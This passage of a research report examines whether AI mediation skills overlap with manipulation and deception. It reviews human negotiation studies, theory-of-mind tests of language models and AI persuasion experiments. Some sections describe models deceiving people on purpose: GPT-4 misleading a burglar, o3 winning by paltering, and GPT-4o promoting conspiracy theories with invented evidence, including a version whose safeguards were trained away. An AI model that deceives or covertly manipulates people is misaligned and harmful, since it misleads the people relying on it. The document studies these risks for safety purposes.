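Pairs of business students acted out the sale of a filling station. The buyer's highest permitted price was below the seller's lowest, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller needed money for a sailing trip and a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. They could agree on a lower price plus a job if they learned enough about each other, as Alder and Birch did with the spare pumps.

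In the first study, 35 pairs negotiated and then answered a personality questionnaire. Pairs that scored higher on perspective-taking reached a deal more often, but the evidence only just met the usual threshold (p = 0.050). Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong one time in twenty. The second study was an experiment with 76 pairs. When the buyer tried to imagine the seller's thoughts and interests, 76% of pairs made a deal, compared with 54% when the buyer imagined the seller's feelings and 39% when the buyer concentrated on their own role. The gap between 76% and 54% could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Sellers were happiest with buyers who had imagined their feelings.

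In the third study, 73 pairs negotiated eight issues as a recruiter and a job candidate. The two players cared about some issues to different degrees, so they could gain by trading one for another. The best possible deal was worth 13,200 points to the pair combined.

| What the recruiter focused on | Recruiter's average points | Candidate's average points | Total | Pairs with a perfect deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
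| Their own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| The candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| The candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

Compared with recruiters who focused on their own role, those who considered the candidate's thoughts created 1,189 more points and took 705 of them. Considering the candidate's thoughts therefore made the deal better for both sides and helped the recruiter get a larger share. Recruiters who considered the candidate's feelings also seem to have found a better deal, but the candidate got the benefit.

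The students were not mediators, and the study did not measure deceit. Galinsky and colleagues suggested that empathy might do more good in mediation, where people often arrive angry and want someone to hear them. The Glass Hammer's *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* describes later experiments by members of the same group that suggest the two skills suit different tasks. Perspective-taking helped more when success depended on reading an opponent's strategy, while empathy helped more in a coalition-forming game where players had to sense who felt close to whom.

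### When perspective-taking makes people worse

In *When perspective taking increases taking* (2006), Epley, Caruso and Bazerman studied how people divide a scarce resource. Some participants considered only what would be fair for themselves to take, while others first thought about what would be fair for everyone else. Thinking about others led people to say that a smaller share was fair for themselves, but they then took more. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006), the same three psychologists suggested that this happens because people who imagine a competitor's point of view expect the competitor to be selfish, so they act selfishly first.

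Jason Pierce, Galinsky and two colleagues found a similar pattern with dishonesty in 2013. In one of their tests, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, participants thought about someone they had either competed or cooperated with, then tried four anagrams and reported how many they had solved. Two of the anagrams had no solution, so anyone who claimed more than two was lying. Perspective-takers were more likely to exaggerate if they had thought of a competitor. In other experiments, perspective-taking in a competitive setting led people to use underhand negotiating tactics and to deceive a partner for gain. Pierce and colleagues argued that perspective-taking amplifies the existing relationship, making people warmer when they cooperate and less ethical when they compete.

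This matters to anyone settling a dispute, because "try to see it from their side" is standard advice. If Birch's director imagines what Alder is thinking, she may imagine a bluff and prepare one of her own. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) also warned that someone who believes they have done most of the work may resent the others more after thinking carefully about what each of them contributed.

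These experiments are all limited because telling people to take someone's perspective may not help them understand that person any better. Epley and two colleagues later ran 25 experiments testing whether the instruction helped people judge others' emotions, spot lies or predict a spouse's preferences, and found no consistent improvement. Talking to the other person did help. The instruction therefore probably changes what people attend to and expect without changing their skill much. The negotiation studies are good evidence that setting affects conduct, but they can't show much about what would happen if someone became more skilled. Ding's experiment is more relevant to that question, but its subjects were three years old.

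### Understanding without caring

Research on personality suggests that people can understand others without caring about them, so gains in theory of mind may not be a safeguard in themselves. In 1996 James Blair and colleagues gave 25 psychopathic offenders and 25 other inmates an advanced theory of mind test, which used the same kind of stories that Gao later adapted. Psychopathy involves callousness and a lack of remorse, but the psychopathic group did as well as the other inmates. In 2018 Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers found that psychopathic prisoners could take another person's viewpoint when the task called for it, but were less likely than other prisoners to do so automatically.

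Machiavellianism is the trait of seeing others cynically and being happy to manipulate them. Tünde Paal and Tamás Bereczkei (2007) found that Machiavellians were neither better nor worse at reading minds than anyone else. The better mind-readers in their sample tended to be more cooperative.

Stéphane Côté and colleagues (2011) measured how well people understood ways of managing emotions, which is one part of emotional intelligence. Among people who cared a lot about being moral, those with more of this knowledge behaved more generously in a game about sharing. In a separate study, Machiavellians with more of it admitted to more unkind behaviour at work, such as embarrassing colleagues in public. Both results are correlations, and the second relies on self-reports, but they fit the idea that social skill makes people better at pursuing whatever they already want.

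### Rivalry or shared goals

Evolutionary researchers disagree about why people became so good at understanding each other. *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), edited by Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, emphasised the pressure of living among rivals. An animal that needs its group for protection but competes with it for food and mates gains from outwitting its companions. In South Africa, Byrne and Whiten watched a young baboon approach an adult female who had just dug up something to eat. He looked around and screamed as though she had attacked him. His mother came running and chased the female away, and he ate the food. Byrne and Nadia Corp (2004) found that primate species with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, deceive each other more often. However, a baboon could learn a trick like the false scream by accident, without any idea of what its mother believed.

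Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello (2007) argued that the abilities that make humans special evolved through cooperation, and that rivalry can't explain them. These abilities include forming shared goals, attending to things together and informing each other for no immediate gain. Their best evidence is that chimpanzees mostly fail to infer where food is hidden when a person helpfully points at its container, but can work it out when a person reaches for the container as a rival would. Human infants understand the helpful gesture soon after their first birthday.

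The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Moll and Tomasello accept that competition shaped primate intelligence in general and say only that cooperation shaped the human addition. But the accounts have different consequences for the shared-skills argument. If theory of mind grew mainly out of rivalry, a mediator is using skills that evolved largely for outwitting rivals. If Moll and Tomasello are right, some of a mediator's skills, such as setting up a goal that both sides recognise as theirs, are less useful to someone trying to exploit them. Either way, an ability's origin does not settle its present use, since con artists can exploit trust that evolved for cooperation.

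### Why people may be a poor guide to language models

The human evidence best fits the view that mediation and manipulation share only a component, theory of mind. Children who gained theory of mind told more selfish lies when they could win a sweet and more kind lies when they could spare someone's feelings, so motive and setting determined which kind they told. But nobody in these studies trained people to mediate and then measured whether they had become better manipulators, which is the evidence required to support the shared-skills argument.

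Language models also differ from people in ways that could strengthen or weaken the link. Children have wants before they develop theory of mind, and parents can only nudge those wants. Developers train a model's dispositions as well as its abilities, and a user can give it a new role in one sentence, so the competitive settings that corrupted Pierce's participants may be easier to create for a model, or their effects may be easier to train away. Most people also hold back from cheating partly because they feel guilt or expect to meet the other person again, and it is unclear what would hold a model back. The children in Gao's study had lost their new skill after six months, whereas a model keeps what it has learned until someone trains it again, and its developers can copy it as many times as they like.

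## Theory of mind in language models

Theory of mind is the obvious candidate for a single ability that connects AI mediation with AI deception. A mediator in the pump dispute has to notice that Birch is wrong about Alder's finances, and a liar has to judge which falsehood Alder will believe. Children who learned about other minds told more lies, both selfish and kind. It is harder to test whether language models have this ability, because the standard tests for children are famous stories that probably appear in the models' training data.

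### Predicting a belief and changing one

A false-belief test like the ones psychologists give children might go as follows. Alder's warehouse manager keeps the pumps' test certificates in a grey cabinet, and a clerk moves them to the safe while she is at lunch. Where will she look when she gets back? The right answer is the cabinet.

People also have beliefs about beliefs. Suppose the manager saw the clerk through the window, but he didn't notice her. She now knows that the certificates are in the safe, while he believes that she believes they are in the cabinet. His belief about her belief is second-order, and further layers are possible. Negotiations involve many such beliefs. For instance, Alder can correct Birch's mistake about its finances only if it realises what Birch thinks.

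Both questions ask an onlooker for a prediction. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them is enough to answer the first correctly. They call this skill associative, since it links visible cues to likely behaviour. A causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind uses that causal model to choose actions that will change someone's beliefs and desires. A clerk who wants the manager to find the certificates leaves her a note, and a clerk who wants to hide them waits until the manager is out of sight. If the shared-skills argument is right, mediators and manipulators both need planning theory of mind, but most tests of language models have measured prediction.

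### The early results

Keller and Eisenmann review the first round of tests in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Michal Kosinski asked a research assistant, who didn't know his hypothesis, to write forty new false-belief stories so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a larger set of published tests. It matched people on false beliefs and did better than them at recognising irony and other non-literal language, though critics replied that the tests were probably in its training data.

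Tomer Ullman had already raised a more basic doubt in 2023, concluding that the language models of the time probably did not have theory of mind. In one classic story, someone finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and most people conclude that she expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered that she expected chocolate.

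In 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many of the errors models made on Ullman's altered stories came from a poor grasp of the physical world. When the researchers spelled out that a person can see through a transparent bag, many of the errors went away. A model that doesn't infer that someone can see into the bag may still be able to work out what she believes once it is told that she can. The early dispute was therefore not settled, and it concerned models that are now several generations old.

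### Where testing stands in 2026

Newer tests make a model act on what it infers about others. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model a profession each and the same four words, and told them to pick the same word without communicating. Versions of the game differed in which players knew the other's profession, and the prompt always told both players who knew what. For example, a surgeon and a chef might see "scalpel", "saucepan", "knife" and "year". If each knows the other's profession, "knife" is the natural choice. If only the surgeon knows both professions, the chef has no reason to look for a shared word and will probably choose "saucepan", so the surgeon should too. If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and choose "year".

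Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated on the expected word almost every time in the first two versions. Most of the other thirteen models, all tiny to medium-sized, did so in about 20% to 30% of games when only one player knew both professions. When neither player knew both, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Many failures happened because a model treated its private knowledge as shared. This would be a serious fault in a mediator, which could accidentally reveal Birch's limit after learning it in a private meeting.

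The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models may be somewhat inflated. The same model wrote the word lists, so its own associations may have suited the game, and Rocca and colleagues tested no other top model. Still, the study shows that theory of mind can help with coordination, as the first premise requires.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models could create beliefs in characters through actions rather than conversation. A model received a goal, such as making one character believe another was in the break room. It could move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers and change their state. To create a false belief, it might let Liam see Ava in the break room, send him out, and then move her. The harder goals combined several beliefs or called for beliefs about beliefs.

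GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks. It was the only one of the six models to do better than the human participants, who had first passed two simple screening tasks, but its success varied more than theirs across settings such as a hospital or a military base. The older Claude 3 and 3.5 Haiku did worst. GPT-5 did about as well when it had to cause beliefs as when it only had to answer questions about them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse when it had to cause them.

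All the models, and the people, were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. Slater and colleagues call this a good sign for alignment, but by their own account of the task, a model creating a true belief only has to make sure that the character sees what is there, while one creating a false belief must also hide something. The gap may therefore reflect difficulty rather than reluctance to deceive, and a more capable model could close it.

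The evidence is mixed on whether theory of mind simply grows with general ability, as the common-cause reading of the shared-skills argument would suggest. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that a 2026 study of 41 open-weight models by Trott and colleagues found larger models more sensitive to what characters knew. But in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) found that open-weight models had improved at reading comprehension without a comparable gain in theory of mind. If their result holds for stronger models, theory of mind is at least partly a separate skill that training could improve on its own.

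### Evidence for a common basis

Part of the case for a common basis follows from what deception is. To plant a false belief on purpose, a deceiver has to understand that beliefs can be false and that other people's can differ from its own. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists theory of mind as a requirement of strategic deception, alongside situational awareness and the pursuit of goals. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes theory of mind as supporting prediction, coordination and manipulation. This reasoning covers only deliberate deception. A model can also mislead people without representing what they believe, for example by repeating a misleading phrase because similar phrases earned approval in training.

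Thilo Hagendorff tested the link between theory of mind and deception in a study published in 2024. In one scenario, a burglar wants to steal an expensive object but doesn't know which room it is in, so he asks the model. GPT-4 named the wrong room in nearly all the simple cases. In a harder version, the burglar expects a lie, so the model has to tell the truth to mislead him. GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer about 71% of the time when prompted to reason step by step. Earlier models, which were also worse at understanding false beliefs, mostly failed. Hagendorff also found that adding a few sentences meant to bring out a Machiavellian attitude made the model more likely to deceive.

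GPT-4 was better than its predecessors at nearly everything, so general ability could explain why the two skills arrived together. The scenarios were also short written puzzles that involved no real person and in which deception was the clever answer. They show that GPT-4 could work out which statement would mislead someone, but they can't show that theory of mind was what enabled it to do so.

Researchers can get closer to an answer by looking inside the models. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether language models use the same internal machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to understand what someone means beyond the literal words. For example, a listener who considers the speaker's state of mind will realise that "lovely weather" is ironic when said in a downpour. If the machinery is shared, damaging the part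 that handles theory of mind should also impair pragmatics.

Across 48 open models, those that scored higher on theory-of-mind tests also tended to score higher on pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on grammar and basic inference tests did. This helps to rule out general language ability as the explanation, but not general reasoning ability.

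The causal experiment used 20 of the models and a method from brain research.

1. The researchers assembled pairs of story types that were alike except that only one required thinking about a mind. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them while he is out. In its counterpart, a printed bus timetable is out of date. Both contain something false, but only the first contains a false belief.
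2. They recorded which of the model's internal units responded differently to the two types, and kept at most the top 1%.
3. They set those units to zero and tested the model again on theory of mind, pragmatics and general language.
4. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units that had hardly distinguished the two types.

Zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than zeroing the comparison units did, but it did not clearly lower scores on general language. This pattern favours the view that theory of mind and pragmatics share machinery, and the researchers call their evidence "suggestive".

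Zeroing the theory-of-mind units reduced theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the study's statistical scale, only 0.06 more than zeroing the comparison units did. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from zeroing that many units, whichever ones they are. The drop in pragmatics was also not clearly larger than the drop in general language. Zeroing the theory-of-mind units hurt the models' ability to track which object is where, so the shared units may be part of a general system for following a changing situation, which a model might use to read a recipe.

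This experiment did not test mediation, and its closest test of deception is discouraging for the shared-machinery view. Tsvilodub and colleagues used one set of stories that asked whether a remark was literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, and the units they found with it did not have the predicted effect. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* adds narrower evidence that models reuse the slot for a simple belief when they handle a belief about a belief. Together these studies make it plausible that social skills in language models overlap internally, but they do not show that mediation and deception use the same parts of a model.

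### Finding out what someone wants

Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite. In their game, a persuader tries to win a target over to one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects the same three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target also has its own likes and dislikes.

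The researchers chose the effects so that neither silence nor full honesty would work. In their example, the target likes safety, speed and trust, and the persuader wants proposal A. With simple scores filled in to fit the example, the target's choice changes as it learns more:

| What the target has heard | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the persuader | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
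| A speeds up development, and C weakens safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Those two facts, and that B improves both speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by revealing two true facts and withholding two others, which is paltering. The target ends up better off than with C, but worse off than if it had known everything. Alder was in much the same position when it accepted a poor settlement that was still better than a trial.

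In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, while in the hidden condition it has to ask. This difference makes the game a test of planning theory of mind, because in the hidden condition the persuader has to learn what the target knows and values, work out which facts would change the target's choice, and share only those facts.

The first targets were "rational bots", simple programs that answer questions truthfully, never volunteer information, and change their choice only when a fact gives them reason to, so charm and emphasis do not affect them. A persuader who revealed facts at random would win at most about 7.5% of games. The researchers then replaced the bots with people. In one experiment the people were given a set of values to act on and a bonus for choosing well, and in another they followed their own values. The persuaders were human volunteers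 or o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Target | Condition | o3's success rate | Human persuaders' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

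o3 was excellent at persuading the bots when it could see their mental states, but no better than chance when it had to discover them. The human persuaders did about as well either way. When the mental states were hidden, the humans asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, close to the two they needed, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. Revealing extra facts was the wrong strategy because the bots became harder to persuade as they learned more.

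The same habit worked well on people. With human targets in the hidden condition, o3 won at least as often as human persuaders did, though the difference could have been chance. In the revealed condition, it did clearly better. When people in the hidden condition acted on assigned values, o3 asked fewer than one question every two games and still persuaded about half of them.

To see why people were easier to persuade, the researchers checked how a rational bot would have responded to the same conversations. In the hidden condition with assigned values, the bot would have sided with o3 in 2% of games, while o3 won 51% against people. For human persuaders, the figures were 2% and 34%. People revealed what they wanted without being asked, and may have gone along with the persuader when two options looked equally good. With assigned values, they almost never picked an option worse than the bot's,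 so they did not seem to be choosing foolishly. When targets used their own values, persuaders could also change what they cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that strict safety controls often hide problems.

The human-target results come from small samples. Moore and colleagues discarded more than half the games in those experiments, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their stated values, and the 94% comes from 18 games. When they relaxed the exclusions, o3 still beat people in the revealed condition, but its large improvement from the hidden to the revealed condition with people's own values did not hold up.

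### What follows for the first two premises

Moore and colleagues' results count against the second premise, at least if it is read as a strict claim about what manipulation requires. The researchers designed the game so that a fully informed target would reject the persuader's proposal, so winning usually meant steering someone away from their best choice. With cooperative people, o3 could do that by supplying plenty of arguments, without first finding out what they thought. Training a mediator to understand people better may therefore add less to its power to manipulate trusting people than the argument assumes. But limiting a persuasive model's theory of mind will not make the model safe, because it can persuade people without much theory of mind.

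The rational bot, by contrast, behaved like a wary target. It volunteered no information and ignored rhetoric, and only persuaders who tried to find out its mental states did better than chance. If theory of mind links mediation to manipulation, the link is probably strongest when the person being manipulated is on guard.

Mediation may require learning more about the parties than persuasion does. The best part of the pump settlement came from discovering that Birch needed spare pumps before spring, which arguing for a price, however well, would not have revealed. This supports the first premise for disputes in which the parties hide their interests, though the Habermas Machine shows that some mediation requires learning much less. It also suggests a weakness in AI mediators, which asked fewer questions than people did in Li and colleagues' study.

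The revealed condition is more worrying for mediation because people tell mediators things in private. An AI that knows Birch's limit, Alder's fear of a trial and what each firm misunderstands has much of the kind of information o3 was given when it won against the bots three times as often as human persuaders did. A company that gave a model detailed customer records would put it in a similar position. The weakness o3 showed in the hidden condition offers little protection if an AI gets the missing information through its job.

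Moore and colleagues' negative result is open to several objections. They tested only one model, although an earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, had failed in the same way in the group's previous study. They also used only one kind of game, with a target unlike any person. They note that o3 might have failed for reasons other than lacking a causal model of minds, such as planning poorly over several steps, losing track of who knows what, or relying on conversational cues that the bot never gives. The software that sorted messages into questions and disclosures may also have made mistakes. When o3 could see the target's mind, it succeeded 65% of the time, so it could work out which facts would change a choice. The failure therefore seems to lie mainly in gathering the information and using it at the right moment.

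Newer models may not share the weakness. GPT-5 provides the best evidence so far. In Slater and colleagues' simulated rooms, it outperformed people at producing particular beliefs. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* that it also matched people in one strategic game and beat them in another. But Slater and colleagues told the model which beliefs to produce, and the strategic games involved watching an opponent's moves rather than asking questions. The AI mediators in the SoCRATES benchmark had to infer hidden priorities from conversation, but their scores mix understanding with persuasion. A newer model that passed the hidden condition would strengthen the second premise for wary targets. It would not change the finding that an AI can sway cooperative people without understanding them well.

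## Persuasion and manipulation

In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 persuaded cooperative people by giving them many arguments, without first working out what they thought. Honest mediators also give people arguments, so the difference between mediation and manipulation may depend less on how well an AI understands people than on what it tells them, what it leaves out, and why.

### Informing, persuading, deceiving and coercing

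Suppose the AI in the pump dispute wants Alder to accept £700,000. It informs Alder if it sets out the offer, the legal costs and the odds at trial, and leaves the decision there. It uses rational persuasion if it argues for the offer with reasons Alder can check, such as that a trial is worth only £600,000 to Alder on average. It deceives Alder if it invents a limit on what Birch's board will pay. It coerces Alder if it threatens to tell Alder's bank what Alder told it in confidence, because the threat leaves Alder only one sensible choice.

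Manipulation is harder to classify than persuasion or coercion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, point out that persuasion and coercion are nearly opposite morally, but both are open, since the target usually knows what is happening. People who have been manipulated, by contrast, tend to find out only afterwards, if at all, and then feel played.

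*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on language models, treats rational persuasion and manipulation as kinds of persuasion. Manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides, and deception is manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. Paltering therefore counts as deception even though every statement is true. Jones and Bergen reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can tell the truth but misleads people when its instructions or rewards favour doing so. A mediator secretly working for Birch would fit that description.

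They also accept that there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion when someone picks true facts to support a case. Even informing people involves choosing what to tell them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of nutrition labels, which might steer shoppers towards health and away from taste by what they list.

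### What makes influence manipulative

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. The influence is hidden if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware. This definition fits a mediator who learns in a private meeting that Alder's finance director dreads a trial before the end of the year, and quietly builds its timetable around that fear.

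Guilt trips and nagging are a problem for this account, because people usually notice them and still call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who openly lays on guilt has probably tried and failed to hide the strategy, and so has only attempted manipulation. That reply seems strained for nagging, which works by being noticed. Radim Belohrad's *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* proposes instead that manipulators hide their intentions, even if their methods are in plain view. Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation threatens people's autonomy, their capacity to decide for themselves. *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether a given technology reduces autonomy.

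The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as trickery. On his view, as described in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. An AI that frightened Alder with Friday's deadline would be manipulating if it knew the deadline was harmless, but just wrong if it sincerely believed otherwise. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes this view as influencer-centred. It is awkward to apply to machines because it depends on the influencer's beliefs and intentions, and researchers disagree about whether language models have any. The trickery view also leaves out pressure that falls short of coercion, such as sulking until a friend gives in. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle accepted that trickery and pressure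 each cover only some of the clear cases and looked for one account that would cover both.

Michael Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence, which need not involve a trick. Manipulators want their influence to work, but they don't choose their methods in order to show the other person good reasons. An AI trained only to maximise the number of settlements would fit this description, even if it had no view of what Alder ought to believe. The drawback is that the description also covers a mediator who offers both directors comfortable chairs in the hope of softening them, because a comfortable chair is not a reason to settle.

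*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging a system by incentive, intent, covertness and harm, rather than settling on one definition of manipulation.

- A system has an incentive to influence someone if changing that person would help it reach its objective. Researchers can check for this by drawing a causal influence diagram, a map of which things affect which, and asking whether changing the person is a route to the reward. A mediator that earns a reward for each signature has an incentive to lower Alder's hopes of winning in court. One that earns a reward for accurate summaries has much less.
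- Intent need not involve a mind. On the definition in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which uses incentive, intent and covertness to identify the purposefully manipulative techniques that the European Union bans, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness means that the person doesn't know how the system is influencing them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats it as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation, again because of guilt trips.
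- Harm is what the influence costs the person.

Carroll and colleagues add that a system's incentive to influence people depends on its ability to do so. A system that can influence people easily will often have a reason to, because its rewards depend on what they do, while one that can barely affect them gains little by trying. In the shared-skills argument, persuasive skill is a capability that doesn't affect propensity. If Carroll and colleagues are right, making a mediator more persuasive could also change what it tends to do, unless its developers choose its rewards carefully.

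### Three hard cases for a mediator

Honest mediators often do things that look a little like manipulation. For example, the AI might tell Alder about the quick payment, the saved legal fees and the future orders, but never mention that Birch might pay more. If Birch finds another batch of failed pumps on Monday, the AI might wait until Wednesday to tell Alder, whose director is furious about something else. Or it might privately tell each director that they are the reasonable one.

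| Account | Stressing only the benefits | Delaying the bad news | Flattering both directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative if Alder thinks it is hearing a balanced account | Hidden, but it exploits no weakness | Not manipulative if the directors recognise flattery |
| Trickery | Manipulative if the AI thinks the drawbacks should weigh with Alder | Not manipulative, since the aim is a fitting reaction | Manipulative if the AI does not believe the praise |
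| Careless influence | Manipulative if the AI chose these facts only because they work | Not manipulative if the AI waited so that Alder could weigh the news | Manipulative, since praise is no reason to settle |
| Four marks | Incentive and intent; covertness and harm depend on the deal | Intent and covertness, but little harm | Incentive and intent, with little harm if the deal is good |

A salesman who mentions only the benefits misleads few people, because buyers expect it. Alder would likewise discount a one-sided account from Birch's lawyer, but it has no reason to discount one from a neutral mediator, so the same omission from a mediator misleads it more. The AI could avoid most of the problem by telling Alder that it is arguing for accepting and that Alder should also hear the case against.

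Every description favours something, but that is not a good defence of the AI. A settlement of £820,000 is £220,000 more than Alder could expect from a trial and £680,000 less than the invoice. The AI has to mention one of these figures first, but it can give Alder both. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers this kind of defence with the example of a crowded underground train, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other but are still not entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

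The delay is innocent only as long as Alder makes no decisions in the meantime. If Alder signs on Tuesday, or lets a deadline for going to court pass, the AI has concealed a fact relevant to a decision, which would be wrong under all four accounts.

Accounts of manipulation disagree most about flattery. Charm is the first item on the Stanford Encyclopedia's list of tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, although its targets often recognize it. In the pump dispute, an AI that tells each director that they are the reasonable one also has to keep up two contradictory stories, which the directors may compare after the deal. Specific, true praise, such as thanking Alder's director for answering every letter within a day, avoids that risk.

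Selective emphasis, careful timing and compliments can each be honest or manipulative, depending on why the AI uses them and whether the person would mind if they knew. A filter that blocked all three would stop good mediators from working and would still let through facts chosen to mislead.

### Whether persuasive power depends on truth

The largest comparison of AI and human persuaders provides little evidence that true claims are far more convincing than false ones. If they were, manipulators would be at a disadvantage and an honest mediator would lose little by being honest.

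*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, typed messages to a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. From the change in their ratings, the researchers subtracted the change seen after a chat with an AI about a neutral topic.

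AI shifted people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. It beat random members of the public by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from the same firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. People who talked to the AI gave nearly 15 pence more than people who talked to the canvassers.

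The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours with it, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was zero.

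Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage to the amount of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

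This did not directly test the effect of accuracy, because nobody randomly assigned persuaders to be accurate or inaccurate. The limits on the AI also changed speed, length and number of claims together, and 13 group averages can fit a line well for many reasons. Still, the result matches *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg led. It found that conversations packed with information persuaded best, and that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

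In the experiments, strangers communicated by text and could not copy and paste, so salespeople or friends talking face to face might do better. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections, but less so about mediation, where the effect only has to last until someone signs an agreement.

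### The same model arguing for and against conspiracies

A direct test of whether truth makes an argument more persuasive needs the same persuader to argue both sides of a question. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and were randomly assigned to talk with an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. The AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Most people sent four or five messages before rating the theory again. The first three studies had 2,724 participants, and a fourth had 1,272.

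The first study used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whose safeguards the researchers had trained away. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. Arguing for the truth did produce more large shifts, with 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. However, when the researchers pooled all four studies and kept only the conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, people rated the debunking AI more highly.

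In the second study, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when asked to promote a conspiracy and lowered it by 12.9 when asked to debunk one. Its ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, and it tried to promote the conspiracy in 97% of the conversations where it was asked to. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour after a conversation full of invented evidence.

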